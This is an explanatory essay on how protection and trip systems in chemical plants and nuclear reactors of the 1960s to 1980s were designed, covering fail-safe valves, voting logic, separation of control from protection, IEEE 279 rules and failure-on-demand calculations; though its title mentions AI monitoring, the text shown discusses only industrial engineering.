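# Safety monitors in process control: how abort systems of the 1970s and 1980s were built, and what they teach about monitoring AI

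## Control, protection and the safe state

Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have two automatic systems. The control system keeps the process running at its intended conditions. The protection system acts only when it detects a dangerous condition, and then forces the process into a safe state, in which the hazard is gone and the plant can remain without further control action. Chemical and nuclear engineers also call the protection system a trip, shutdown or safety system. In the 1970s and 1980s they built these systems first from relays and later from computers, and many of their design rules aim to stop a fault in the control system from also disabling the protection system.

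A heated reaction vessel shows how control and protection work together. Steam heats a batch of chemicals that should stay at, say, 120 °C. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller adjusts a valve in the steam line by small amounts to hold it there. If the controller fails and leaves the valve wide open, the temperature climbs, and the vessel may burst unless something intervenes. Engineers call this a demand, meaning an occasion when the process becomes dangerous and the protection system must act.

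Designers have to expect demands on the protection system. In its guidance, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, does not let a plant claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. An alarm and an alert operator would catch some of these failures, but HSE assumes in the same guidance that an operator typically fails to act correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. Rushton, in *The Selection of Trip System Configuration*, considers an alarm often good enough, but turns to automatic protection where the response has to be fast or where nobody is constantly on site.

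### From sensor to valve

Three parts carry out the protective action in sequence. The first is a sensor, here a second thermometer with its own cable. The second is the logic, which compares the reading with a fixed limit of, say, 150 °C. Together, the sensor and logic form the safety monitor, the part of the protection system that takes measurements, compares them with limits and determines whether action is needed. The third part is the final element, here a second valve in the steam line. Compressed air holds this valve open against a spring. When the temperature rises above 150 °C, the logic cuts the current to a small pilot valve, the air escapes, and the spring closes the steam valve, so the vessel cools.

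This automatic shutdown is called a trip. In a reactor it is also called a scram, which the *Scram* entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods. Operators can also start a scram by hand.

The protection system has its own valve because the fault may be a stuck control valve, and HSE warns designers not to assume that a control valve can shut off a line completely. The logic also latches, which means that once it has tripped, it stays tripped until an operator resets it. Without the latch, the steam would return as soon as the vessel cooled below the limit, and the failed controller would heat the vessel again.

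The spring needs no outside supply, so if the air line breaks or the plant loses electricity, the valve closes as it would in a trip. A protection system is fail-safe when a fault or loss of power within it causes a trip. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, adopted in 1971, required a version of this for reactors. If the protection system is disconnected, loses power or air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire and steam, it must fail into a safe state or into another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

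The term "fail-safe" covers less than it seems to. An engineering standard from LANL, the Los Alamos National Laboratory, ties it to the loss of activation energy and does not consider faults inside the instrument. Under the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the term has meaning only for a stated failure in a stated situation. The steam valve is fail-safe against a loss of air but not against a stem that has corroded in the open position. A protection thermometer that sticks at 120 °C will let the vessel overheat without any sign of trouble.

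Such faults stay hidden because the protection system rarely has to act. A stuck thermometer in the control system soon spoils a batch and somebody investigates, but one in the protection system can go unnoticed for years until a demand occurs. Engineers therefore run periodic proof tests to reveal hidden faults. HSE wants some of these tests to exercise the whole chain, from the connection with the process to the valve, which it says is frequently the least reliable part. As a rule of thumb, it sets the test interval at a tenth of the time between demands or between failures of the protection system, whichever is shorter. If the controller fails every eleven years, that means testing at least about once a year.

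Engineers learned to use fault rates and test intervals to calculate the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the protection system does not act when a demand comes. Testing also introduces risk, because to test a single channel on a running plant, technicians usually have to bypass it, deliberately disabling it for a time. Rushton lists failure to re-arm the system afterwards among the errors that make very frequent testing counterproductive.

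### Missed demands and spurious trips

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a demand and let the hazard occur, or it can shut the process down when nothing dangerous has happened, which is called a spurious trip. Designers can reduce either error fairly easily if they accept more of the other.

A limit of 130 °C would stop a runaway earlier than one of 150 °C, but ordinary temperature swings would sometimes cross it. The number of thermometers involves a similar trade-off. If the designer adds a second thermometer and lets either one trip the plant, both must fail before the system misses a demand, but a false high reading from either one shuts off the steam, so false trips roughly double. If the designer instead requires both thermometers to agree, false trips become rare, but a single stuck instrument defeats the protection. In general, a system of *n* channels that trips when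 *k* of them agree can lose *n* − *k* channels to silent faults and still protect the plant, and it can absorb *k* − 1 false alarms without tripping.

In the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia (1998), Brazendale, a specialist in safety-related control systems at HSE, gave figures for this trade-off from a draft international standard. All four arrangements below have thorough self-checking and are designed to meet the same target, a probability of failure on demand between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They differ in how often technicians must test them to meet it and how often they trip needlessly.

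| Channels that must agree | Interval between proof tests | Mean time to a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| One out of two | 36 months | 0.8 years |
| Two out of two | 3 months | 1,281 years |
| Two out of three | 48 months or more | 168 years |

The table covers only random hardware faults. Operators and maintenance staff also cause false trips, so no plant should expect to run for 1,281 years without one. The pattern matters more than the values. With two channels, the designer must choose whether to reduce false trips or failures to trip. A third channel makes this trade-off less severe. In two-out-of-three voting, three parallel channels each measure and decide, and the process trips when any two agree to trip it. Rushton ranked six arrangements by each kind of error and found the two rankings almost exactly opposed, except that two-out-of-three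 voting beats a single channel on both. It also makes testing easier, because technicians can set one channel to its tripped position and work on it while either of the other two can still shut the plant down.

Engineers disagree about how much a spurious trip matters. Lundteigen and Rausand report in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that the international standard IEC 61508 counts it as a safe failure, while OREDA, a reliability database of the oil and gas industry, counts it as critical because it stops production. The standard's view partly fits the steam valve. But Rushton observes that shutting down and starting up are generally more hazardous than steady running, and that one trip can set off others in plants that share heat and materials. Frequent false trips also lead operators to see the system as a nuisance. Sometimes the false action is itself the accident, as when an airbag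 inflates during normal driving. A low rate of spurious trips is therefore partly a safety requirement, so minimising missed demands is not enough.

Voting also cannot detect an error that all the channels share. If residue from the reaction coats all three thermometers, they all read low, and the system accepts a wrong temperature. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent channels together. A shared power supply can cause one, as can a mistake in the specification from which every channel was built. Brazendale calls this class of failure the limiting factor on what a protection system can achieve. The usual defence is diversity, the use of different measurements, equipment or programs for the same protective purpose. On a sealed vessel, a pressure gauge could back up the thermometers, since pressure rises with temperature and residue on a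 thermometer doesn't affect the gauge.

### Four kinds of separation

Engineers often say that protection must be "independent" of control. The word can refer to at least four arrangements, and a plant can have some of them without the others.

Separation of function means that the control system makes the product and the protection system prevents harm. The two jobs call for opposite responses to the same fault. Summers (2007), in *The evolution of plant automation*, notes that engineers often configure control functions to keep the plant running after a detected failure, but configure protective devices to go to the safe state. A control system can also acquire a safety function that nobody assigned to it. HSE gives the example of a batch controller that measures out reagents. If the wrong quantities could react violently, the plant needs another safeguard besides the controller.

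Separating the equipment means giving the protection system its own sensor, logic, valve and wiring. Summers's practical test is that either the control system or the protection system should be able to fail completely while the other remains fully functional. HSE also considers the separation of power supplies, cable routes and the rooms that house the equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission's criteria were less strict. They let the two systems share a component, provided that what remains after the component fails, or after someone removes it, still meets every requirement for the protection system.

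Operators want to see the protection thermometer, and comparing it with the control thermometer is a good way to discover that one of them has drifted, so some signal has to leave the protection system. Summers recommends that in most cases the control system should be able to read from the protection system but never write to it. In hardware, an isolation device lets a signal pass one way and stops faults, such as a short circuit on the control side, from passing back.

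The last kind concerns people. Summers writes that in older plants, different personnel and departments designed and maintained the two systems. If one technician instead calibrates both of a vessel's thermometers against the same reference, and that reference reads low, both thermometers will read low even if their wiring is separate. HSE therefore lists maintenance procedures and personnel among the shared elements. For each of these, a designer must explain how the systems remain independent.

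Separation means paying for a second sensor and a second valve, but Summers argues that merging the systems costs more. Control accounts for over 90 per cent of the input and output signals in a typical plant, and engineers adjust it constantly. In a merged system, each adjustment could accidentally alter a protective function, so the plant would have to manage the whole system as rigorously as it would otherwise manage only the protection system.

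### Why the monitor can be simpler

The controller on the steam line must continuously calculate how far to open the valve, given the size of the batch, the delay before heat reaches the thermometer and any heat the reaction adds. The monitor has the simpler task of checking whether the temperature is above 150 °C. Rushton describes a trip system as essentially a control loop with two states. The monitor also doesn't need to diagnose the fault, because a failed controller, a jammed valve and a mistyped target temperature all push the temperature past the same limit.

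A device with so little to do can consist of a few relays, and engineers can test it on both sides of its limit. Summers reports that simple protective functions stayed in relays and trip amplifiers after programmable electronics had taken over the complicated ones. A computer in the same role can fail in new ways. Early users found that the processor could halt, or that an output could stick without warning. One remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that forces the safe output if the computer fails to reset it in time. It detects a computer that has stopped, but may miss one that runs on schedule with a wrong limit in its memory.

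This simple design depends on measuring something that reliably indicates the danger. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that keeps a reaction cool. A speed sensor on the shaft will still read normal after the blades have fallen off, so the guidance recommends measuring torque. In some chemical processes, the right limit, and even the right action, also depends on the stage the batch has reached.

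### When stopping is not enough

The steam-heated vessel is a simple case because closing one valve ends the danger. According to the IAEA, any move from normal running to a safe state requires a signal to start it, a force to carry it out, and a means of continuing in the new state. In the vessel, the thermometer supplies the signal, and the spring both closes the valve and holds it closed. Many processes cannot meet the third requirement so easily.

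If the chemicals react with each other and give off heat, the temperature may keep rising even after the steam is shut off. The protection system then has to take further action, such as injecting an inhibitor or starting emergency cooling. HSE calls this active protection and says its weakness is that it depends heavily on power, water and other supplies. Cutting the power, which made the spring-closed valve safe, could stop the cooling here.

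Nuclear reactors always have this problem to some degree. A scram stops the chain reaction within moments, but the radioactive fission products keep decaying and releasing heat. According to figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70 immediately after shutdown, about 20 within the first hour and about 10 within the first day. Without cooling, this heat is enough to melt the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore required a separate system to remove the residual heat, which must work on either on-site or off-site electricity alone, even with one component out of action.

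An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the closed steam valve, because switching off its engines or flight controls creates a hazard. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it must keep working after a fault. One definition collected in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) requires the system's objectives and performance to stay the same despite any single failure. Spare channels therefore keep the aircraft operating, whereas in the vessel they make sure that the process stops. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) notes that designers can put critical sensors and control units in different parts of an aircraft, so that a fire or an impact in one place leaves the others working.

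## Hard-wired trips and the first rules of separation, to 1975

Until the 1970s, engineers built most protection systems from relays, switches and compressed-air valves. These systems ran no program, and the connections between the parts determined when a system tripped.

### Relays and compressed air

A relay is an electromagnetic switch. While current flows through its coil, the magnet holds a pair of contacts together, and when the current stops, a spring pushes them apart. A simple trip circuit for the steam-heated vessel runs from a low-voltage supply through a row of contacts, one after another, then through the relay's coil and back to the supply. The first contact opens if the temperature passes 150 °C, the next opens on high pressure, another opens if the stirrer stops, and the last opens when someone presses the emergency stop button. In normal running all the contacts touch and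 the coil stays energised. The relay's own contacts carry current to the pilot valve that keeps the steam valve open. If any contact in the row opens, the coil loses its current, the relay's contacts open, and the steam valve shuts.

A second pair of contacts on the same relay provides the latch. These contacts are wired in series with the others, so once the relay has released, they keep the circuit open even after the vessel has cooled. To restart, an operator presses a reset button that briefly bridges them. The coil pulls in again only if every other contact in the series is closed.

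In *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, Isaac told a symposium of British chemical engineers in 1960 that alarm contacts usually open in a dangerous condition, so that a broken wire, a blown fuse or a burnt-out coil has the same effect as a high temperature. A contact that closed on danger would work only if the wire was sound and the supply was live when the danger arose. Some faults can still keep the circuit closed when it should open. Contacts can weld together, or two worn wires can touch and carry the current around an open contact. Neither fault shows until a demand or a proof test.

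Compressed air can do the same job. Pressure in an air line holds the steam valve open, and any of several small pilot valves can close it by venting the line, though a blocked vent can prevent a trip.

Relays can also vote. Suppose three thermometers each control one of three relays, A, B and C. The designer wires three parallel paths for the steam valve's current: one through contacts on A and B, one through B and C, and one through A and C. If only A's contacts open, the path through B and C still carries the current. If the contacts on any two relays open, all three paths are broken and the valve shuts.

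The logic in this arrangement is just the layout of the cables. Rasmussen (1968), at the Danish research establishment Risø, pointed out in *On the Reliability of Process Plants and Instrumentation Systems* that this let engineers model a relay system's reliability in advance, because almost all of its failures came from wrong information reaching the logic. They could rarely do so for the semiconductor circuits that had begun to replace relays, because one faulty element could alter the logic in complicated and unforeseeable ways.

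Connecting many contacts in series makes spurious trips more frequent. If each of ten contacts opens falsely once in ten years, the plant has a spurious trip about once a year. Isaac warned that a momentary overload in one safety circuit could blow a fuse and stop the whole plant, and that operators often had trouble finding which measurement had caused a shutdown. He wanted designers to think very carefully before automating shutdown extensively, since stopping could cost more, or be more dangerous, than carrying on. He knew of two-out-of-three voting from nuclear reactors and thought the consequences of a shutdown there were serious enough to justify it, but he did not expect most chemical plants to need it.

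### Hazards that controllers created

Isaac, who worked for the instrument maker Foxboro-Yoxall, thought automatic control made plants safer overall. Controllers corrected a process more gently than a person could, and some processes, such as the catalytic cracking of oil, were almost impossible to run by hand. But he called the controller "a blind device with no power of discretion". Engineers designed it for a normal range of conditions, and outside that range it could make matters worse. Operators also watched an automated plant less closely, so a large deviation could go further before anyone noticed.

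He gave the example of a gas-fired heater whose coil ruptures. Fluid stops flowing past the thermometer, so the reading falls and the controller opens the gas valve wide. Another hazard arises at the start of a batch. A common type of controller adds up past errors, and during a long warm-up the total grows so large that the controller does not cut the heat until the temperature has passed its target.

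His most instructive case is a furnace with pneumatic instruments. A transmitter converts the temperature into air pressure, from 3 pounds per square inch at the bottom of the range to 15 at the top. If the air supply fails at the transmitter but not at the fuel valve, the controller registers a very low temperature and turns the burners up to maximum. The furnace will overheat even if the fuel valve is fail-safe, with a spring that closes it when its own air fails. Isaac's remedy was to reverse the signal, so that high temperature corresponds to low pressure. A loss of air at the transmitter then registers as overheating, and the controller cuts the fuel.

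The same fault could also disable the alarm. According to Isaac, alarms in pneumatic plants were most commonly triggered by a pressure switch on the transmitter's output. On this furnace, a switch set for high pressure would never act once the air pressure was lost. For the highest degree of safety, he recommended an alarm with its own measuring device, a different method of measurement, a separate connection to the plant and an isolated power supply. He added that only the most critical duties would get all of this, because providing it throughout the plant would mean duplicating most of the measurements.

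Even an independent instrument has to be fast enough and in the right place. A thermometer in a protective pocket responds slowly, and Isaac warned that a recorded peak of 10 degrees might have been 15 or more. He said the overheating in the Sellafield reactor went undetected because the fuel element that failed was in a channel without a thermocouple.

Operators could also defeat the equipment. Isaac had seen or heard of some who screwed down leaking safety valves and wired out alarms and trips. Indicator lamps could reveal some of this, but he regarded the extreme cases as a problem for management.

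### The first process computers

Digital computers reached process plants at about this time, and a computer failure could do more damage because one machine could now influence every controller. In *Building Reliability Into Digital Process Control Systems*, Aiken described how the American company TRW proposed to limit that damage. The computer read temperatures, pressures, flows and chemical analyses, calculated better operating conditions, and adjusted the set-points (target values) of ordinary controllers, which still moved the valves. Aiken thought it impractical and uneconomic in many cases to let the computer replace those controllers.

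Aiken had good reason to expect failures. A machine of this kind contained some 6,000 active parts, so to average a month between failures, each part had to average only one failure in 6,000 months, or 500 years. He reduced the risk of failure with sealed relays, components that ran well below their rated limits, and a memory in which normal operation could not overwrite the permanent program. He also left out printers and punched-card equipment wherever possible, since such mechanical equipment caused about 90 per cent of the malfunctions in business and scientific computers.

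Several further defences were designed to limit the effects if the computer failed anyway. Immediately before calculating a new output, the computer ran a test problem that used every type of instruction. If it got the wrong answer, it stopped, left all outputs at their last values and warned the operator. The program also compared each new output with the previous one, and if the change exceeded a set maximum, the computer held the old value until it had repeated the calculation. In another version, it moved the output by one small step, so that a random error could do little harm before the next pass corrected it.

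Adjustable mechanical stops, independent of the program, limited how far the computer could move each set-point. Solenoid valves, held in position by the computer's power supply, connected the computer to the controllers. If that power failed, the solenoids released and control passed to the standby system, in which operators adjusted the set-points by hand. In the pneumatic version, the last pressure remained in the line while the operator matched the manual setting to it, so the process did not jump. Aiken wanted operators to practise this often enough to remain good at it.

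Aiken called these features fail-safe, but he used the term differently from trip designers. When his computer lost power, the plant kept running under simpler control, whereas a relay trip that lost power stopped the plant. His separate hardware protected the process against computer faults, but trips like Isaac's were still needed to protect against a runaway reaction or a failed controller.

Optimising and protecting were also less separate in practice than in the wiring. Aiken's computer checked measurements against limits, extrapolated trends and looked for leaks by comparing the material entering and leaving the plant. After an alarm, it could take corrective action through its normal outputs or through special relays. These checks gave useful early warning, but the same computer both influenced the process and assessed its condition.

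Rasmussen explained why that could not be the last line of defence. A controller works in a closed loop, in which it acts, measures the result and corrects itself. A trip works in an open loop, so it cannot correct its action if that turns out to be wrong, and the action is usually drastic. The decision to trip must therefore be highly reliable, and Rasmussen concluded that it should rest on a simple criterion, such as a fixed limit on one measurement. He also held that the decision could be automated only if engineers could define a safe state that the plant could reach from any circumstances.

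An emergency stop is expensive, so Rasmussen wanted a second, more discriminating system to deal with lesser faults first. This system needed far more data processing, perhaps a digital computer, and the extra equipment made it more likely to fail. He thought such failures could be covered by several computers working together or by a simpler, independent safety system above the computer. He doubted a third option, often suggested, of automatic equipment that tested the monitor and secured the process when it found a fault. In many cases, he thought, this merely moved the reliability problem into the testing equipment.

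### The nuclear rules

Chemical companies could treat these arguments as advice, but reactor builders in the United States soon had to follow them. In August 1968 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) issued its standard 279, six pages of proposed criteria for protection systems. IEEE (1968) described the criteria as minimum requirements, so a system could meet them all and still be inadequate. Omitting any one of them would usually indicate that the system was inadequate.

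The second edition, IEEE's *Criteria for Protection Systems for Nuclear Power Generating Stations* (1971), ran to twelve pages and had much greater force. US regulations require plants with construction permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 to meet either that edition or a 1991 successor. NRC (1975), newly responsible for licensing reactors, asked its reviewers to pay particular attention to the protection system as IEEE 279 defined it. That definition covered the equipment from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that carry out the action, so it excluded the valves and control-rod drives themselves.

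The standard's central rule is that no single failure within the protection system may prevent it from acting when it is needed. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015) explains how reviewers apply this rule. They first assume every failure that the accident itself would cause. They also assume that equipment without a safety qualification either fails or keeps working, whichever is worse. They then add one random failure, and the protection system must still cope. Reviewers must also assume that any fault testing cannot reveal is present, and such a fault does not count as the one random failure.

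The clause on channel independence requires redundant channels to have separate power sources, physical distance or barriers between them, and isolation devices wherever signals pass from one to another. The channels may not share a sensing line or a switch for testing or reset.

A separate clause on control and protection requires the signal to pass through an isolation device when a protective measurement also feeds the control system. NRC applies that requirement to all instrumentation and control systems in a plant. Electrical isolation alone does not satisfy the clause, because the control system's behavior must not prevent protection either. NRC also asks whether a control failure could produce conditions worse than engineers designed the safety systems to handle. Even an undamaged protection system could be too slow or too weak for such an upset.

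IEEE 279 also turned some of Isaac's management problems into design requirements. Operators sometimes need a bypass, for example because a trip on low coolant pressure would prevent a cold reactor from starting. The operator may apply the bypass, but the equipment must remove it automatically when conditions no longer justify it, and NRC's guidance gives the operator no role in the removal. The control room must show which channels are out of action. Only qualified staff may have access to the means of bypassing, and they need the control room operator's permission. While the reactor is running, technicians may not test by disconnecting wires or fitting temporary jumpers, improvised changes that are easy to forget to undo.

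Once a protective action has begun, it must go to completion. Designers ensure this with a "seal-in", which works like the relay circuit's latch but holds the whole protective action. Without it, valves could stop halfway if a measurement dipped back below its limit for a second. Because a sealed-in action is hard to stop, the NRC allows designers to delay the seal-in until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, provided the response remains fast enough.

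How a safety system should fail depends on what it does. The NRC expects a reactor's trip functions to fail into the tripped state. For systems that start emergency cooling or other accident equipment, it accepts a safe state chosen in advance for each component, which is often the state the component is already in.

The Atomic Energy Commission's General Design Criteria of 1971 have the force of regulation and state the same ideas as IEEE 279 more broadly. Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act automatically, to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable upsets and to start safety equipment in an accident. Criterion 21 covers reliability and requires designers to make testing possible while the reactor runs. Criterion 22 requires independence between channels and, as far as practical, diversity in what they measure or how they work. Criterion 23 is the fail-safe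 requirement. Criterion 24 limits the connections between control and protection, and is the source of the Commission's condition for letting the two share a component.

Neither document set a numerical reliability target. NRC staff still judge a protection system by rules like these and accept calculated reliability only as additional support.

### One sensor in both systems

In Isaac's furnace, one fault could both start an accident and silence the alarm for it. IEEE 279 has a rule for the same situation in a reactor.

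Suppose a reactor has three detectors that measure its power, and the protection system scrams the reactor when any two read too high. To avoid adding a fourth detector, the designer also sends the signal from detector A through an isolation device to the controller that moves the control rods. Detector A then fails and reads low. The controller responds as it should to low power and withdraws the rods, so the real power rises. The reactor now needs a scram, but detector A still reads low and won't count toward the two high readings required.

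This fault started in the protection system and passed forward to a working controller as an ordinary signal with the wrong value, so the isolation device cannot stop it.

Detectors B and C can still scram the reactor if both work, but the design does not comply with IEEE 279. When one random failure both creates the need for protection and disables a protective channel, the standard requires the remaining channels to be able to act even after a second random failure. The first failure counts as the cause of the accident, not as the single failure the protection system must tolerate. If B also fails, only C can vote for a scram, and two-out-of-three logic needs two votes.

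The designer can meet the rule in several ways. The simplest is to give the controller its own detector, so that a failure of that detector leaves all three protective channels working. A designer who wants to keep the shared detector can add a fourth protective channel. Under two-out-of-four voting, A can start the upset and B can fail, and C and D will still scram the reactor. Letting any one of the three original channels trip the reactor would also meet the rule, but it would cause more spurious trips.

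The rule also has to hold while technicians have a channel out of service, so it matters how they take it out. Suppose they are testing channel D of the four-channel design when A fails and causes the upset, and B then fails too. If they have set D to its tripped position, C and D supply the two votes needed and the reactor scrams. If they have bypassed D, only C votes to trip and the reactor does not scram.

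The clause also covers a single event that causes several failures, such as damage that disables all the channels for one measurement while upsetting the controller. Adding identical channels may not help, because the same event can disable them too. The designer needs other channels that the event cannot disable, or some other way to limit the consequences. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives US regulators independent advice, repeatedly raised this kind of problem. NRC's *Item C-13* describes how the committee's concern about identical components failing together grew to include sensors that serve both control and protection, and failures that trigger one another in sequence. The single-failure rule could not be used to predict the probability or consequences of such events.

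The American rules therefore allow sharing but require extra channels and analysis. Canadian regulators required complete separation of safety systems from control systems, which is a simpler rule. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum defended this rule in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (2012). They argue that dividing a program into modules simplifies each part but moves much of the difficulty into the connections between them. A fully separate safety system has almost no such connections, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. They concede that nobody has a good measure of this kind of complexity, and the principle behind their argument is a conjecture. The analysis above gives it some support, because giving the controller its own detector removes most of the failure combinations that a reviewer of the shared design has to trace. Wassyng and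 colleagues also report pressure to relax the rule, which they say comes from manufacturers, not regulators.

### ICI's high-integrity protective systems

The chemical industry's closest counterpart came from ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company. In about 1971 its engineer R. M. Stewart described what he called high-integrity protective systems, for the few processes where an ordinary single trip was not reliable enough. One such process reacts ethylene with oxygen, and the gas can explode if the proportion of oxygen rises too far. Isaac had described the same danger in similar oxidation processes, where plants had to keep the gas mixture within a very narrow range, but the only protection he reported there was warning devices.

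Stewart's design had redundancy in the whole chain, from the instruments that start a trip through the voting equipment to the valves that cut off the feed. It covered more of the chain than IEEE 279 did. A plant with three good oxygen measurements but only one shut-off valve cannot rely on stopping the feed if that valve fails. The protective equipment was separate from the control system because it had to work even when the control system failed. ICI also used a numerical risk target to decide how much redundancy to install, which the nuclear rules of the time did not require.

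The name stayed in use after the relay era. HSE's *Control systems* applies it to electronic systems that work continuously or face frequent demands and are a plant's main means of reducing risk. HSE adds that the designer must still look for a safer process before installing one.

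## Calculating how often a trip fails, 1965 to 1980

To build to a numerical risk target, ICI had to predict how often a protection system would fail to act. Reliability specialists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority worked on the same problem. The core of the method is a few lines of algebra.

### From failure rate to accident rate

Suppose a single trip protects the steam-heated vessel, and hidden faults that would stop it from acting occur at an average rate of *L* a year. Technicians test the trip every *T* years, find any such fault and repair it at once. The probability that the trip has failed *t* years after a test is about *Lt*, as long as *Lt* is small. This probability rises in a straight line from zero to *LT*, then drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is *LT*/2. Since a demand can come at any moment, this average is the probability of failure on demand.

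If the vessel has two channels and either can trip it, the system misses a demand only when both have failed. The probability of that at time *t* is (*Lt*)², which averages (*LT*)²/3 over the interval. Squaring the single-channel average would give (*LT*)²/4, which is too low because the two channels' probabilities of having failed rise together through the interval. Testing the channels alternately staggers these rises and lowers the average to 5(*LT*)²/24.

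Two-out-of-three voting misses a demand when any two channels have failed. Three pairs can fail, each with probability (*Lt*)², so the total is 3(*Lt*)² and the average is (*LT*)². If a system has two channels and both must agree to trip, a fault in either prevents the trip, and the average is *LT*.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand gives the accident rate, but only when demands are much rarer than tests. If the vessel overheated every day, a new fault would nearly always lead to an accident before the technicians found it, and accidents would happen at close to the fault rate *L*.

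To calculate the rate of spurious trips, we use a second rate, *S*, the number of times a year each channel falsely signals danger. A single channel falsely trips the plant *S* times a year, and two channels that can each trip it do so 2*S* times. Under two-out-of-three voting, a false signal trips the plant only if a second channel also signals falsely before the technicians clear the first. The first false signal arrives at a rate of 3*S*. If it remains until the next test, it lasts *T*/2 on average, and the chance that either remaining channel signals falsely in that time is 2*S* × *T*/2. The plant therefore trips falsely about 3*S*²*T* times a year.

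The table applies these results to channels that each develop one dangerous fault and one false signal every ten years (*L* = *S* = 0.1). Technicians test the channels every quarter, and the vessel overheats once every two years.

| Channels that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | Accident about every | Spurious trips per year | Spurious trip about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | *LT*/2 = 0.0125 | 160 years | *S* | 10 years |
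| One out of two | (*LT*)²/3 = 0.0002 | 9,600 years | 2*S* | 5 years |
| Two out of two | *LT* = 0.025 | 80 years | *S*²*T* | 400 years |
| Two out of three | (*LT*)² = 0.0006 | 3,200 years | 3*S*²*T* | 130 years |

The refining-industry quarterly PTQ (2024) gives the same formulas for failure on demand. Its formulas for spurious trips are slightly longer, but they reduce to the ones here when false signals are rare. It warns readers to use the formulas only for comparing arrangements, not for real designs.

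Compared with a single channel, each two-channel arrangement doubles the rate of one kind of error, while two-out-of-three voting makes accidents 20 times rarer and false trips about 13 times rarer. In *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, Lees explains that ICI's high-integrity systems used voting to limit both kinds of error, though simple single-channel trips remained more common.

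More frequent testing lowers all four probabilities of failure on demand, but only up to a point. If each test bypasses the single channel in the example for an hour, its probability of failure on demand is lowest, at about 0.005, when tests are about two and a half weeks apart, and weekly tests would raise it. An error that leaves the trip disabled after one test in a thousand adds 0.001 to the probability, whatever the test interval.

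### Common causes and shared sensors

The results for several channels assume that the channels fail independently. Engineers usually correct for this assumption with a single fraction, the share of a channel's failures that would disable all the channels at once.

Suppose common causes account for 10 per cent of failures. These failures occur 0.01 times a year and defeat the voting, so they behave like failures of a single channel and add 0.01 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.00125 to the fraction of demands missed. The independent failures, at 0.09 a year, add (0.09 × 0.25)², or about 0.0005. The two-out-of-three system now fails on 0.00176 of demands, and the vessel has an accident about every 1,140 years rather than every 3,200. Common causes account for about 70 per cent of the missed demands.

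Once common-cause failures are included, changing the voting doesn't help much. Letting either of two channels trip the vessel would give an accident every 1,400 years, compared with every 9,600 years under the simple formula. Even with an unlimited number of identical channels, any one of which could trip the vessel, the interval would be no more than 1,600 years, ten times that of a single channel. That limit depends on the common-cause fraction, which a designer cannot determine from a circuit diagram.

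Sharing a sensor between control and protection is even more harmful. Suppose the single trip's thermometer sticks at a low reading 0.05 times a year, which is half of the trip's dangerous faults. If the trip has its own thermometer, this fault does no harm until some other failure overheats the vessel, and technicians will probably find it before then. If the controller shares the thermometer, as in the reactor example, this fault alone causes an accident about every 20 years, compared with every 160 years from all causes when the thermometers are separate. Testing every week would hardly help, because the fault causes the vessel to overheat straight away and also stops the trip from responding.

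The multiplication gives the wrong accident rate because *LT*/2 is the chance that the trip is in a failed state at a random moment. The accident rate depends on the chance that the trip is in a failed state when a demand comes, which is one if the shared thermometer caused the demand.

The same reasoning applies to the shared reactor detector that IEEE 279 guards against. If that detector fails, both remaining detectors must work, so the probability of a missed scram is *LT* instead of (*LT*)². With the failure rate and test interval of the example, *LT* is 40 times higher. Lochbaum (2018) reports in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that a failure in instruments common to control and protection caused an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho in November 1958. Stephen Hanauer, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, argued for separating the two sets of instruments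 when the committee reviewed licence applications in 1966 and 1967.

### Where the numbers came from

Finding a realistic value for *L* was harder than the algebra. According to Lees, engineers probably had more failure data on instruments than on most other equipment, and the data seemed to apply quite widely across plants. Much of it was available only commercially, for example from the data bank of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Systems Reliability Service. Green and Bourne's textbook *Reliability Technology* (1972) was one of the few published compilations.

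In 1975, Lawley and Kletz of ICI proposed that a trip could replace a pressure-relief valve if it was ten times as reliable. Wilday, Shaluf and Foster later applied this rule, in *Comparison of Pressure Relief and Instrument Protective Systems*, to a vessel that separates crude oil from gas and water. They calculated that the relief system, including its pipework and flare, would fail on about 2% of demands, so the trip could fail on no more than 0.2%. They also allowed for failures with a common cause, mistakes in testing and an hour out of service at each test. With these allowances, no single-channel trip could meet the target at any test interval, but three level switches with two-out-of-three voting could if technicians tested them every nine weeks.

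Wilday and colleagues also point out that a relief valve may still save the vessel if it opens late, but a failed trip will not work however high the pressure rises. This difference helps to justify a stricter target for the trip. They found failure data scarce and of dubious quality, and recommended a substantial safety factor on the calculated results.

The method reached its largest scale in 1975 with the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, which estimated the risk from two American reactors. The analysts drew event trees, which start from an upset, such as the loss of cooling water, and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate the probability at each branch, they drew fault trees, which start from the failure of one system and trace back the combinations of component faults that could cause it. They then calculated each accident's frequency by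 multiplying the frequency of the upset by the probabilities along the branches. The study put the chance that a reactor core would melt at about 5 in 100,000 per year.

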